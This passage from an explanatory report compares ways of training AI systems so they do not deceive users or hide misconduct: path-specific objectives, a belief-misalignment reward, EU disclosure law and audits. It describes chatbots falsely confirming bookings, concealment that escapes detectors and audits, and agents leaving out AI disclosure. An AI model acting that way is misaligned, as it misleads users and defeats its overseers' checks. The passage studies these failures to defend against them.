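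Suppose we treat users' suspicion as the delicate state and, when scoring the misleading posts, fix it at zero, the level an honest post would produce. The open and hidden versions then both score 10, and the honest post scores 6. Hiding no longer raises the score, but suspicion was also the only penalty for misleading people, so both misleading versions now score higher than the honest post. This remedy therefore needs another penalty for the misconduct itself, for instance from an audit.

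In the booking case, the result depends on the default. If the default is an honest report, the calculation assumes the user knows there is no ticket, so a false "done" earns a thumbs-down. If the default is a false "done", the calculation assumes the user doesn't know. The developer would then have to predict how a user would rate an admission of failure if reading it didn't reveal the failure, and no data could settle that.

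Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate but allowing the recommender to influence their loyalty. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy was barely lower, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster.

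The method makes an agent indifferent to the delicate state, which is safe only if the side effects of the agent's other behavior are harmless. For example, a reward for confident replies could still make errors harder to notice.

The method also requires a causal model that includes how people's beliefs respond to what they read. Beliefs are hard to observe, and for effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs. Developers can get that quantity from a simulator if they trust the simulator. For the click-driven recommender, Everitt and colleagues proposed a frozen model of users' opinions, which is a simple version of the same idea and easier to build.

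### Rewarding conversations that leave people better informed

The opposite approach keeps the listener's beliefs in the reward and compares them with the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment. They describe a situation by a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and have a language model estimate how strongly the listener believes each one before and after a conversation. The measure is

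(total error after − total error before) / number of the speaker's messages.

Suppose a house has no garage, but after two messages from the seller, a buyer goes from 50 to 90 per cent sure that it has one. If the buyer's other beliefs don't change, the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2. The score is the same whether the seller lied or let the buyer draw the wrong conclusion from true remarks. If the buyer already believed the house had a garage, correcting the mistake gives a lower (better) score than saying nothing.

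Across 60 conversations, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, compared with 0.61 for a count of the speaker's false statements.

The team then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B as a seller trying to get a buyer to come to a house showing. In the table, scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and lower misalignment is better.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
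|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for task success only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning for both aims (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO is the Kahneman–Tversky method that Williams and colleagues also used, and PPO is another standard algorithm. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception. The raw measure is negative when a conversation brings someone closer to the truth. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means that beliefs became neither more nor less accurate, so the percentage has no simple meaning, though the fall is large either way.

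Task success also dropped by about a quarter. The model trained only for task success did no better, so the drop may have come from the reinforcement learning rather than from greater honesty. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of task success.

Abdulhai and colleagues evaluated the trained models with the measure they had trained them on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from conversations that the judging model misreads, and human ratings of the trained seller would help show whether this happened. They trained only on the housing task, where the list of relevant facts was short and known in advance. The list could be just as short for a booking chatbot (is there a ticket, for which flight, at what price), but nobody could write one for a chatbot that discusses marriages or politics.

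### Requiring disclosure by law

Legislators can also require disclosure that a system is AI, so that the system doesn't control whether users learn this. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers may leave it out where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but the standards body BSI says the Commission wants this exception read restrictively.

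Article 50's chatbot rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social media bots and AI agents among the systems the rule covers. An agent must also disclose the person it acts for. The guidelines exclude recommender systems, so the rule doesn't require an explanation of how a feed works.

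A separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video could help platforms recognise such content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

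American state laws tend to be narrower. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice where a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

A fine on the company doesn't change the training reward unless the company builds it in. Disclosure rules work best where the interface displays the notice, because the model's replies can't remove it. An agent that sends its own emails is harder to control. Under the guidelines, a provider who can't predict whether an agent will deal with people should build and instruct it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent then has to write the disclosure itself, and if recipients reply less often when they know a machine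 wrote to them, training on replies will favour messages that omit it.

Even with perfect compliance, users learn only whether they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot can display the notice and still confirm bookings that don't exist. The Commission also states in the guidelines that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system's use lawful.

### Whose scrutiny each change protects

| Change | Scrutiny it protects | What can still escape |
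|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Review by people with the full record | Faults the reviewers can't recognise |
| Ratings after the outcome | The user's judgement of the results | Faults that never come to light |
| Penalty on concealment | The detector's check on each reply | Concealment the detector misses |
| Path-specific objectives | The user's suspicion, as something the system has no reason to lower | The misconduct itself, and side effects on suspicion |
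| Training on listeners' beliefs | The user's grasp of a list of facts | Facts that are not on the list |
| Compulsory disclosure | The user's knowledge that it is a machine | Everything else the machine does |

For a booking chatbot, the best starting point is probably to check every reply against the tool's log, since the check is cheap and the log records what the tool actually did. Ratings collected after the travel date would catch errors the log doesn't show, such as a ticket booked for the wrong day. A platform that ranks posts has no such record, so it would have to rely more on audits, which are expensive, and on detectors, which need audits to show what they miss.

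A developer who feeds every audit result into the reward has no independent check left, because training then favours whatever the auditors overlook. Part of the audit sample should therefore be kept out of both training and the choice between versions. If a developer audits 5 per cent of outputs and sets aside a fifth of those audits, the penalty in the misleading-posts example has to exceed 35 points instead of 28.
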